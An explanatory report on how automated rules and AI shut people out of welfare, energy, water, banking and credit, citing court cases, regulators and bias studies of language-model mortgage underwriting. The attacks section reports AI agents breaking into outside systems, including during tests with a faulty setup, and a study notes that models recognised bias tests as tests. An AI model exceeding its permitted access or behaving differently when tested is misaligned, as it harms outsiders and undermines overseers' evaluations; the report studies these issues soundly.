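In March 2023 a man called Bogdan tried to renew the assistance he and his four young children depended on. Officials told him he had too much money in the bank, 90,000 dinars (about €770). He said he had no bank account. The welfare office could not tell him which account the money was in, and left him to get proof that the information was wrong (Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation*).

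The number of people on social assistance fell 17%, from 211,266 just before the register began (European Data Journalism Network's *Serbia, algorithmic discrimination rehearsals*) to about 176,000 in August 2023. Amnesty concedes that it is unclear how many people lost their benefits because of the register. Some may have found work or moved abroad, and others may really have been over the limit. But the fall is large enough that the government ought to be able to explain it, using the data in its own register.

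Rights groups have supported a challenge to the law in Serbia's Constitutional Court. In a legal opinion, members of the network ESCR-Net argued that the system seems designed to remove existing recipients and particularly harms Roma. The World Bank, by contrast, calls such registers a "tool for inclusion", RFE/RL reported.

### What these systems can do well

The strongest case for authentication comes from another experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues. Between 2010 and 2012, the state of Andhra Pradesh introduced fingerprint smartcards for pensions and public works programme wages in eight districts with about 20 million rural residents. A lottery again decided which areas got the cards first.

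Workers in those areas received their wages 29% sooner after finishing a job and spent 19% less time collecting them. Their weekly earnings from the programme rose by 24%, although the government spent no more, because the share of wages that went missing fell from 30.8% to about 18%. The share of pension money that went missing fell from 6% to about 3%. The time workers saved was worth more than the system cost. About 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners who had used the new system preferred it to the old one.

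Aadhaar has also given 8% of people in India their first ID of any kind, and migrant workers can now use it to collect rations away from home. People miss out more often for reasons unrelated to Aadhaar. In a large national survey in 2019, 1.5% of respondents had lost rations because of Aadhaar errors and 3.2% for other reasons. For pensions, the figures were 0.5% and 5.7%. But Muralidharan and colleagues point out that even 2% of India's population is more than 20 million people.

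The case for matching is less well documented. Telangana's top IT official, Jayesh Ranjan, told Al Jazeera that the old home visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That is a reasonable complaint, but the state has not published data showing whether Samagra Vedika does better. Governments often count every card they remove as money saved. The parliamentary committee noted that India had "weeded out" 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025 and credited this with helping to target the subsidy better. Without a survey of the people removed, nobody can tell how many of the cards were duplicates and how many belonged to people like Bee.

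### Designs that limit exclusion

Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand both used fingerprint checks to reduce theft, but Andhra Pradesh passed the gains on to recipients, while Jharkhand kept them in the government budget. Muralidharan and colleagues think this difference in priorities explains the results better than the technology does. Andhra Pradesh introduced its biometric cards over several years and never made them a condition of payment. If a fingerprint check failed, staff could take a print on paper or ask a trusted local official to confirm the person's identity. Jharkhand's backup was a code sent by text message, which people without phones could not receive.

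A manual fallback lets a dishonest dealer bypass the fingerprint reader. The state can limit this by recording each use of the fallback and visiting shops that rely on it unusually often, which does much less harm than turning away everyone with worn fingertips.

Checking identity less often would also exclude fewer people. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that people who always use the same shop could be checked online just once a year. If 2% of checks fail, the share of households turned away at least once in a year would fall from about 21% to 2%. A yearly check would still reveal that a cardholder had died or never existed.

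None of this would have helped Bismillah Bee, whose identity was never in doubt. Protection against a bad match has to come before the card is cancelled. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) takes its title from what the Supreme Court told Telangana's lawyers. Muralidharan and colleagues would allow a cancellation only after a home visit and at least 12 months in which nobody had used the card. A visitor would quickly have seen that Bee's family was poor.

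When a family disputes a match, the state can keep supplying food until it has checked the match, much as the Robodebt commission recommended for disputed debts. This costs little. Bee and her husband could buy up to 12 kg of rice a month at 1 rupee a kilo instead of about 40, a monthly subsidy of up to about 468 rupees. If a dispute takes three months and the family is found ineligible, the state has lost about 1,400 rupees, or $17. If the state stops the food and the family was eligible, someone may go hungry, and later repayment does not undo that. If the software suspects that one person holds two cards, the state can block one and leave the other working.

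Jordan's ranking needs a different remedy because the dispute there is about the formula. A family should be able to show a caseworker why its water bill or van does not mean it is well off, and the caseworker needs the power to change the result.

Governments can also find out who has been excluded by asking people. Muralidharan and colleagues tested short phone calls to benefit recipients in Telangana, the state that cancelled Bee's card, and found that they significantly improved the service. Calling people whose cards the state has just cancelled would be a cheap way to find out how often the matching is wrong.

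## How homes can lose water, heating and electricity

A home can lose electricity or gas without anyone coming near it, because a supplier disconnects it, the equipment that runs the network fails, or an attacker interferes with that equipment. Suppliers have mostly disconnected people because of fixed rules and human mistakes. Network operators use machine learning for forecasts and some control, and attackers have begun to use generative AI.

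### How a smart meter stops the supply

British homes had more than 40 million smart meters by September 2025, about 70% of all domestic meters, according to *State of the Market Energy Retail Highlights* (2026) by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator. A smart meter sends readings to the supplier and contains a switch that the supplier can control remotely.

Suppliers seldom cut off a household directly. Instead, they switch the meter from credit mode, in which customers pay after using energy, to prepayment mode, in which they pay in advance. The process usually begins when a customer misses a bill. The billing system flags the debt, and the customer has 28 days to pay. The supplier must then discuss alternatives such as a payment plan, check whether anyone in the home is vulnerable, and give at least seven working days' notice. If it goes ahead, it switches the meter by sending a command over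 the national smart meter network. The meter then deducts the cost of energy, and often a debt repayment, from what the customer pays in. When the credit and any emergency credit run out, the supply stops.

The debt repayment can quickly leave a home without energy. Suppose a customer can afford £25 a week and the supplier takes £10 of it for the debt. If the home uses £4 of energy a day, the remaining £15 lasts less than four days. The industry calls this "self-disconnection", which is misleading when the customer cannot afford to top up.

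A supplier needs a court warrant to enter a home and fit a prepayment meter, but it can switch a smart meter to prepayment remotely without one. Remote switching removes a magistrate's check and the chance that an engineer at the door will notice a cot or a breathing machine.

*Can your energy company force you to have a prepayment meter?* (2023), a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, describes how Susan and John Walker, a couple in their 70s in Scotland, lost their electricity after their supplier, EDF, switched their meter to prepayment. The Walkers paid by direct debit. In December 2022, after days of freezing weather, they came home from a holiday to find that the electricity had been off for two days. The network operator found no fault, and EDF told them to call an electrician, who discovered that the meter showed "no credit". EDF had switched it two weeks earlier,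 acting on a request from September 2021, before the Walkers moved in, and had sent the prepayment card to their previous address. EDF called this a rare individual error and paid them £180.

No part of this process needs AI. The debt flag and the cut-off follow fixed rules. The meter applied its rule correctly, but the household should never have been in prepayment mode.

### Britain's forced prepayment meters

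The Walkers were among many people whom suppliers moved to prepayment without their consent during the energy price crisis. Suppliers fitted 94,201 prepayment meters under warrant in 2022, according to the British government's *Just 3 energy suppliers making up over 70% of all forced installation* (2023). That figure excludes remote switches to prepayment, which numbered more than 25,000 between April and June 2022. If that rate held all year, remote switches were about as common as warrant installations, though some customers may have agreed to them.

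Citizens Advice's *Prepayment rules and protections* (2023) reports a December 2022 survey of 4,384 adults. The results suggested that more than 1.35 million households, about a third of those with prepayment meters, had lost their supply in the past year because they could not afford to top up. About 560,000 of these households included someone with a disability or long-term illness. Forced switching did not cause all of these losses, because many households had chosen prepayment or moved into a home that already had a prepayment meter. But it did cut off a single mother the charity calls Sheema. The day after she asked her supplier for a repayment plan, it remotely switched her meter to prepayment, and she spent the night without power to boil a kettle for her baby's bottles.

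In November 2022, Ofgem (2022) reminded energy suppliers that they must check whether customers are vulnerable before remotely switching them to prepayment. It also expected suppliers to check afterwards that each customer could safely stay on it. Suppliers suspended remote switches and forced installations of prepayment meters in early 2023, after The Times revealed that agents for British Gas were entering vulnerable people's homes.

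Ofgem, the regulator, took more than three years to finish its main review. *Market compliance review* (2026), published in June, found that suppliers should not have imposed prepayment on 1,925 of more than 150,000 accounts, or about 1.3%. Suppliers paid £7.04 million to 46,027 customers. About two thirds of them received roughly £60 each for procedural faults, while the standard payment for a wrongful installation was £1,000. Suppliers also wrote off £13 million of debt and gave £55 million in other support.

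Ofgem's conclusion that wrongful installations were not widespread is too reassuring, because its review left out British Gas, OVO and Utilita, whose cases it handled separately. According to government figures, those three suppliers fitted 47% of the meters installed under warrant in 2022. Even a low error rate is worrying when an error can leave someone without heating or a working medical device. Some suppliers did not automatically exclude customers who depended on electricity for medical reasons, although other checks usually stopped the installation.

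Ofgem's investigation of British Gas covered five years of forced visits and remote switches, according to its *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026). The company agreed to pay £20 million into a redress fund, compensate customers and write off up to £70 million of debt. Ofgem found that managers had learned of some of the failings from an external review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021, but did not fix them properly until the regulator stepped in.

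OVO failed customers who were already on prepayment. According to Ofgem, some ran out of credit and heard nothing from the company. OVO agreed to pay £7 million into the redress fund and give £3.4 million in credit and debt relief. It also began visiting customers who had been without supply for more than 72 hours and had not answered its messages. That is a long wait in winter, especially when a smart meter can report a lost supply much sooner.

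Under the current rules, a supplier must try to contact the customer at least ten times and visit the home before it imposes prepayment. It may not impose prepayment if someone in the home needs a continuous supply for health reasons, is under two, or is 75 or older and has no support. The visit restores much of the in-person contact that remote switching had removed.

Court checks on forced installations remain weak. End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *Three years on* (2026) reports that nine suppliers had resumed these installations by early 2026. The campaign group cites an investigation by The Standard in which a magistrate examined ten applications as a sample for a whole batch. The supplier withdrew two that broke the rules, two others took their place, and the magistrate approved the rest without further checks. The sample suggests that about a fifth of the other applications also broke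 the rules, although a sample of ten leaves a wide margin of error. The Chief Magistrate has begun a review of the process.

Debt rules also affect some groups much more than others. Citizens Advice's *More than a third of Brits worried about affording energy bills* reports a July 2026 survey in which 12% of all households were in debt to their energy supplier, compared with 25% of ethnic minority households and 17% of disabled people. A supplier that treats every debtor the same way will therefore put ethnic minority households on prepayment more often, which may be indirect discrimination. *The Energy Brief* (2026) reports that nearly 2,500 people who sought advice in Scotland between April and June 2026 needed emergency money to keep their energy supply.

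### Prepaid water in Johannesburg

British water companies have no right to disconnect homes. South African cities have had more freedom to do so, and Johannesburg's use of prepaid water meters led to the best-known court case on the subject.

From 2004, Johannesburg replaced the unlimited, flat-rate water supply in Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, with prepaid meters. Each property received 6,000 litres a month free. When that ran out, the meter shut off the water until the residents bought credit or the next month began. The free supply gave eight people 25 litres each a day, but where 16 people shared a property, each had 12.5 litres, little more than a large bucket, for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing the toilet.

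Lindiwe Mazibuko and four other residents sued. Two lower courts ruled that the meters were unlawful, but in *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (2009) the Constitutional Court sided with the city. It held that a meter which stops the water only suspends the supply and does not discontinue it, so the city did not owe residents the notice and hearing required by law before a disconnection. The city did have a problem, since Soweto used a large share of its water and brought in about 1% of the revenue. But residents are left without water whether the supply is suspended or discontinued. The UN committee that derived the right to water in 2002 had taken a stricter view, stating that nobody may lose the minimum essential amount under any circumstances.

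The meters applied a fixed rule and used no AI. As with remote switching in Britain, automation let the supplier stop an essential service without deciding separately about each household, so residents had no decision to contest.

### Do utilities use models to choose whom to disconnect?

Software companies sell utilities "propensity to pay" scores, which predict from a customer's past payments whether they will pay a bill without a reminder. A utility could use these scores to decide whom to disconnect first, but there is little public evidence that utilities do so. Ofgem attributed most wrongful installations in Britain to human error or poor quality checks, and its review does not mention a predictive model.

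The closest British example is a ranking written by people rather than by an AI system. Citizens Advice found that one supplier had replaced Ofgem's guidance on vulnerability with its own hierarchy, which gave households with young children no extra care before a remote switch. A model trained on payment records could easily make the same mistake, because those records don't show whether there are young children in the home. Suppliers may use such scores more widely than the evidence suggests, since they have little reason to publish their debt-collection methods.

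Suppliers could also use the same data to protect people. They can see when a smart prepayment meter runs out of credit, and a rule to phone the customer that day would help without any prediction. This would not work for every home, because about 8.3% of British smart meters do not operate in smart mode.

### Data centres, water and household bills

AI can also make services harder to afford because data centres use water and electricity. Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used about 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) of water in 2021, or 29% of the city's total, according to records the city released after a legal dispute with The Oregonian. The effect on electricity bills is harder to measure. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves about 67 million people and holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring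 Analytics, calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one year's capacity. That is about $140 per person, though businesses pay part of it. Large new customers do not always raise prices, because they share the fixed costs of the grid. Wiser and colleagues (2025), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, found that US states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Whether households pay more depends largely on how much spare capacity a region has and who pays for new plants and power lines.

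### When the control system fails

Electricity, water and heating networks rely heavily on automation, but most of the equipment that opens a valve or disconnects a power line follows fixed rules. Operators use machine learning mainly to predict demand, estimate wind and solar output, find leaks and spot pumps that are about to fail. In some places it also controls equipment, for example by scheduling a water company's pumps or setting the temperature of the water that leaves a district heating plant, which heats many buildings through shared pipes.

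Suppose a broken sensor at such a plant reports 8°C when it is really −8°C outside. The software lowers the temperature of the water in the pipes. Because the water takes hours to reach the edge of the city, residents notice only after a large part of the network has cooled, and reheating it takes hours more. A fixed minimum water temperature, based on a separate thermometer, would limit the damage. But if 50 cities have installed the same faulty software update, they could all have the problem on the same night.

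A fault can spread through an electricity grid in seconds because supply and demand must always match. If an AI service started charging a million home batteries at once, at 3 kilowatts each, demand would jump by 3 gigawatts, the largest sudden imbalance for which the continental European grid keeps emergency reserves.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how such a failure develops. According to an October 2025 report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, voltage rose in Spain and generators disconnected automatically to protect themselves. Many had been helping hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and more generators disconnected. The grid collapsed within about half a minute. Trains stopped, and many people lost phone service and could not pay by card. Operators restored the main grid by early the next morning. AI did not cause the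 blackout, and Spain's government found no evidence of a cyberattack.

Software that only gives information can also contribute to a mass outage. In August 2003, an alarm program at an Ohio utility failed without warning, and the operators did not realise they were losing power lines. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. An AI assistant that wrongly reports no problems could mislead staff in the same way, particularly if they have come to trust it.

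There seems to be no well-documented case of a machine learning model causing a large loss of power, water or heat, but governments take the possibility seriously. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They warned that models can become less accurate as conditions change, that operators may be unable to explain a model's output, and that staff may lose the skills to work without AI. They advised operators not to let language models make safety decisions and to keep a way of running the equipment if the AI fails.

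### What attackers have done

In January 2024, during freezing weather, attackers interfered with the controllers of a municipal heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating, and the company took almost two days to restore it. The industrial security firm Dragos, which described the attack that July, thought the intruders had probably entered the company's network about nine months earlier. Nothing in its account suggests AI played any part.

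There is some evidence that attackers used AI in later attacks, but it is limited. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. They damaged equipment but did not stop the power or the heat, according to a January 2026 report by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team. The investigators suspected that a language model had written part of a destructive program used that day against a manufacturing company, not the heating plant. In February, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Anthropic's model Claude to steal large amounts of data from Mexican public bodies. The security firm that found the breach listed Monterrey's water utility among the victims, but there was no report of residents losing water.

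AI models have also entered real systems when nobody intended them to. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office cited this hack when it warned that AI failures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but an error in the setup had connected them to the internet. None of these incidents is known to have cut off anyone's water or power, but they show that current models can break into some real organisations and that a test can affect outsiders.

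### Could a whole population lose its services at once?

Smart meters are the most literal case of what the UN describes as a cut-off "at the click of a button". In *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010), the security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned that putting a remote switch in tens of millions of homes would give a hostile state a way to black out a country. Ian Levy, then a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, explained in 2016 that Britain's network guards against this by checking sensitive commands separately from the supplier and blocking unusually large numbers of them. Six suppliers hold 92% of the household market, so without these protections a fault or break-in at one of them could affect millions of homes.

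Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies privately fear a major AI-driven cyberattack on banking, internet access, electricity or water, according to Anadolu's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event* (2026), which relayed an Axios report on 9 October. Industry insiders thought it could happen within six to twelve months. They know more than outsiders about their companies' unreleased models, but this does not make them experts on how water companies operate.

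Security experts quoted in Turkey by Özenen (2026), in *Enerji sistemlerinin en büyük siber tehlikesi hala insan! Başıboş yapay zeka değil*, said that the main danger to energy systems is malicious people who use generative AI, not AI agents acting on their own. They said that energy networks were already highly vulnerable and that any attacker is now much more dangerous than before. They share the executives' fear of an attack but disagree with those who worry mostly about AI escaping control. Attacks on utilities so far support their view, since people chose the targets in Lviv and Poland, but the incidents during tests are a reason not to ignore the possibility of AI acting on its own.

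President Trump was more dismissive. Interia Biznes' *ONZ ostrzega przed niekontrolowanym rozwojem AI. Trump* (2026) reported his response to the UN's warnings in September as one word, "nonsense". If that means large populations cannot suddenly lose essential services, it goes too far, because some already have. In October 2023, Israel's government stopped supplying electricity and water to Gaza by order, much as other governments shut down the internet. In January 2026, Russian strikes left almost 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating, about ten times as many as the hackers had cut off in Lviv.

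Attackers could now plausibly use AI to cut off water, heating or electricity to a city or region for hours or days. Hackers have done this without AI, and AI models reduce the skill and time they need and let them work on more targets at once. A nationwide outage lasting weeks is much less likely, because utilities use different equipment and attackers would have to keep many of them from recovering. But this protection weakens as utilities adopt the same software and as models get better with unfamiliar systems.

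How long people go without power or heat also depends on whether staff can run the network by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on manually and restored power within about six hours. A utility that no longer employs enough people to do this would take longer to restore power, whatever caused the failure.

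## How people lose bank accounts and credit

A cleaner whose bank closes her account two days before payday may have to borrow the rent from her sister and ask her employer to hold her pay. Her benefit payments bounce, and her automatic electricity and phone payments fail. If the missed bills reach her credit file, her next loan application may be rejected. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, calls accounts "a necessary part of daily life" in *UK Payment Accounts*.

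Banks use fixed rules and statistical models to look for crime, and lenders use statistical models to score applicants. Most evidence on generative AI in lending comes from experiments.

### Why banks close innocent customers' accounts

Banks must by law look for money laundering. Their software checks payments against rules that people wrote, such as one that flags money arriving and leaving on the same day, and increasingly also gives customers a risk score. A suspicious pattern raises an alert. An analyst then dismisses the alert or reports the customer to the authorities, and the bank may close the customer's account.

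Honest people produce the same patterns. A market trader deposits cash every few days. A refugee collects money from six friends and sends it to a relative in Sudan that afternoon.

Because few customers launder money, most alerts are false, just as most welfare fraud flags can be. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking lobby group, reported that 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. One report can cover several alerts, so somewhat more than 4% of alerts led to a report. The group wanted looser rules and had a reason to make the existing ones look wasteful, but the gap between alerts and reports is too large for that motive to explain.

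Better models can help. HSBC said in 2023 that a machine learning system it had developed with Google raised 60% fewer alerts and found two to four times as much suspicious activity. These are the bank's own figures, and they don't cover what happened to the customers flagged by the remaining alerts.

Whether a bank investigates a suspected customer or simply closes the account depends partly on cost. Suppose an account earns the bank £30 a year, and a proper investigation takes an analyst three hours at £40 an hour. Clearing the customer costs £120, or four years of income from the account, while closing it costs almost nothing. Keeping a guilty customer can cost far more. In 2021 a London court fined NatWest £265 million for failing to prevent money laundering through one business customer's accounts. A bank that considers only these costs will close the account, and it has the least financial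 reason to investigate customers with little money.

Secrecy rules make mistakes hard to correct. In Britain, bank staff who tell a customer about a suspicion report can commit the crime of "tipping off", and US law also bars banks from disclosing these reports. Secrecy is justified because a real launderer who was warned would move the money. But a refugee who loses an account over six payments from friends may get a letter with no explanation, and so never have the chance to say who sent the money.

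Britain has tightened its rules on account closures since the politician Nigel Farage lost his account at the private bank Coutts in 2023. A committee of bank staff had discussed his politics, and software played no known part. The government decided to raise the minimum notice from 60 to 90 days (Mortgage Solutions, 2023). The change applies to contracts made since April 2026, and banks must also give a specific reason. The rules make exceptions for suspected crime, so they help least when a monitoring alert led to the closure.

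### How many accounts, and whose

British firms ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial-crime reasons in 2024/25, ten times the 45,091 they ended in 2016/17, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). Many of these customers were no doubt fraudsters, or people who let criminals use their accounts, but the figures don't show how many were innocent. The FCA does not routinely collect the total number of closures.

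In the regulator's 2023 review of 34 firms, excluding extreme values, firms closed up to 3.4% of their personal accounts and up to 6.9% of their business accounts, according to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report*. They also rejected up to 35.7% of applications for basic accounts, which are for people who cannot get an ordinary one. Britain has no universal right to a bank account. The largest banks must offer basic accounts to people living there legally, but they can refuse if they suspect a crime, so a false suspicion can leave someone without even a basic account.

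In a follow-up review in 2024, the FCA asked firms to make sure vulnerable consumers, charities and pawnbrokers were not losing out (Reuters' *UK financial watchdog pushes banks to improve account access*). The FCA found no evidence that firms had closed accounts over lawful political opinions. But A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Reports on Payment Account Access and Closures* notes that the data on access were limited or unclear, which makes this finding less reassuring.

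Charities that send money to war zones have particular trouble with banks. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two thirds of US charities working abroad reported problems, more often delayed transfers than closed accounts. American Muslims also report banking problems more often than the general public, according to a 2022 poll by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, a research group that studies Muslim communities. Neither survey can show why a bank acted, but name matching is one plausible cause. Sanctions lists contain many Arabic names with several English spellings, so a rule that accepts approximate matches will stop a customer called Mohammed Hussein far more often than one with a typical English name.

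Banks in Britain must check customers against Home Office records of migrants who have no right to be in the country. In 2016 the government's immigration inspector examined a sample of people whom banks had refused under an earlier version of this check, and found that about 10% should not have been listed.

### Bank checks on benefit recipients

Under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, Britain's benefits department, DWP, can require banks to look for benefit claimants who may be breaking the rules. The banks search the accounts into which DWP pays Universal Credit, Pension Credit, or Employment and Support Allowance. They apply a fixed rule, such as looking for savings above £16,000, the limit for Universal Credit, and send DWP the details of the accounts they find.

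The law has safeguards. It bars banks from passing on people's transactions, and banks can face a penalty for sharing too much. An independent reviewer reports on the power every year, and the state pension is exempt. Ministers have also promised that a flag alone will not stop anyone's benefit and that a member of staff will make the decision.

Critics, including the privacy group Big Brother Watch and disability organisations, object that the state is ordering searches of millions of accounts whose owners are not suspected of wrongdoing. The government replies that it needs the information to find overpayments, and expects the whole act to save £1.5 billion over five years. Banks don't pass on details of purchases, so the checks intrude much less than a search of everyone's spending would. But they still cover everyone on these benefits, and a balance is weak evidence of an overpayment.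 A claimant may be holding money for a disabled relative, or have received compensation that the benefit rules ignore. If banks searched the accounts of 8 million honest claimants and wrongly flagged 1%, DWP would have 80,000 innocent people to question.

The outcome for those people depends on whether DWP asks them about the money before stopping their payments. The searches could also make benefit recipients more expensive for banks to serve, giving banks another reason not to want them as customers.

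### Credit scores and thin files

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay, usually from records of past loans, card balances and missed payments. The lender sets a threshold, refuses people below it, and often charges more to those just above it. A person with a "thin file" has few credit records, perhaps because they are young, have recently arrived in the country, or have always paid in cash.

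A thin credit file makes a score less accurate even if the model treats everyone alike. Suppose 100 people with thin files apply for a loan. Sixty have a 2% risk of default, and 40 have a 12% risk. Their records are too short to tell the two groups apart, so the model gives all of them the average risk of 6%. A lender that refuses anyone above 5% turns away all 100, including the 60 it would have approved with fuller records.

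Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly is Noise?* that widely used US credit scores are less accurate for historically under-served groups. Most of the problem came from the credit records, especially files with little credit history, rather than from the models' design or the ban on using protected traits. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in mortgage approval rates by about half. No lender has tried this, and the estimate comes from a model of the mortgage market, but it suggests that better information about people would reduce the gaps more than a better algorithm would.

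### Who gains from new data and models

Lenders can get some of that information from rent payments or bank account transactions. The US lender Upstart applies machine learning to data such as education and employment. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a comparison in which Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Upstart did the comparison itself, but the results are plausible because a lender that can identify reliable borrowers with little credit history has a commercial reason to lend to them.

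Automation can also help by removing human discretion. Howell and colleagues (2024) studied the US government's emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. When small banks automated their lending, they made a larger share of these loans to Black-owned firms. The result may not apply to ordinary credit, because the government guaranteed these loans and banks had little need to judge risk.

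In mortgage lending, *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* links automated underwriting to smaller racial gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. A model can also approve more people overall and still leave some groups further behind. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes research on mortgage data in which replacing a traditional model with machine learning increased the differences in outcomes between racial groups, mainly because the new model found statistical relationships that a simpler one would miss.

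Some gaps between groups have causes other than discrimination by the lender. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, attributes most of the racial difference in US mortgage refusals to risk factors such as credit scores and debt. A gap of one to two percentage points remains, at least partly because of unrecorded risk factors. But accounting for credit scores does not make the result fair if the scores are less accurate for some groups.

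### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Generative models raise a different problem because they learned from general text rather than repayment records. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 real US mortgage applications, each in six versions that differed only in the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). It asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

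The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical applications. Being Black had about the same effect on approval as a credit score 120 points lower. The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. For applicants with a score of about 654, the gaps grew to 13.3 points in approval and 0.47 points in interest, which would add around $35,700 to the cost of an average 30-year loan.

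Lenders would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, so the researchers also tested indirect signals. When they used names that most Americans associate with Black or white people, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approval and 0.10 points in interest. Naming a city with a large Black population raised the interest rate by 0.06 points but had no clear effect on approval.

Repayment records did not justify the difference, since Black and white borrowers in a separate sample of 1,000 real loans fell behind on payments at similar rates.

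When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell by about 60%. Telling the model to obey fair lending law worked less well. All eight models they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but these models date from 2023 and 2024.

Tests of newer models have found much less bias. Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann, Bank of England employees writing in their own names, tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that the model approved applications at much the same rate under both sets of names, but still contained internal signals linked to race. By artificially strengthening these signals, the researchers could reverse nearly all decisions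 of certain kinds. A second AI model, used to search for effective prompts, also found wordings that made Gemma 3 biased without asking it to be.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, consumer credit and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference by race. For credit, they could rule out a sizeable gap when the models rated applicants one at a time, but not when the models ranked applicants against each other. The models recognised the most obvious tests as tests, so the researchers had to disguise some comparisons.

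Both newer studies used only names to signal race, and names had produced small gaps even in the older models. The studies are good evidence of progress, but they don't show how current models would respond to an application that states the person's race. Bowen and colleagues did not expect banks to let an off-the-shelf model decide on mortgages. A more likely use is a chatbot that advises customers on loans and can see their names and addresses.

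### The right to an explanation in the EU

People who are denied credit by a model need to know why before they can challenge the decision. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made it much harder for credit agencies to keep the reasons secret.

The first concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

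Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, argued that only the lender made a decision. Under that reading, the agency would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

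An agency may now produce such a score only if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. But producing the score is not an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank gives it little weight, and an applicant may struggle to prove how much weight the bank gave it.

In the other case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency claimed that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further details.

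The court disagreed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency could tell CK that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

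The ruling lets people find errors in their own data and challenge weak reasoning. It does less to expose discrimination, because an explanation given to one person doesn't show how the model treats everyone else.

Article 18 of the European Union's new consumer credit rules, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), covers any credit check that involves automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the score. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review by a person. Lenders may not use data from social networks or information about health or ethnicity. The rules also forbid discrimination against legal residents of the EU because of nationality or place of residence, and have applied since 20 November 2026 (Skadden's *EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (2025)).

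### Earnest and the US rules

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination and has long required lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Lenders covered by the law have staff who check for discrimination, but their methods vary widely, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study. One lender regarded a model as low-risk if its predicted default rates for each group matched past rates. That test would miss the problem with thin files. In the example of the 100 applicants, the model's predicted default rate of 6% is correct on average, yet the lender turns away 60 reliable people.

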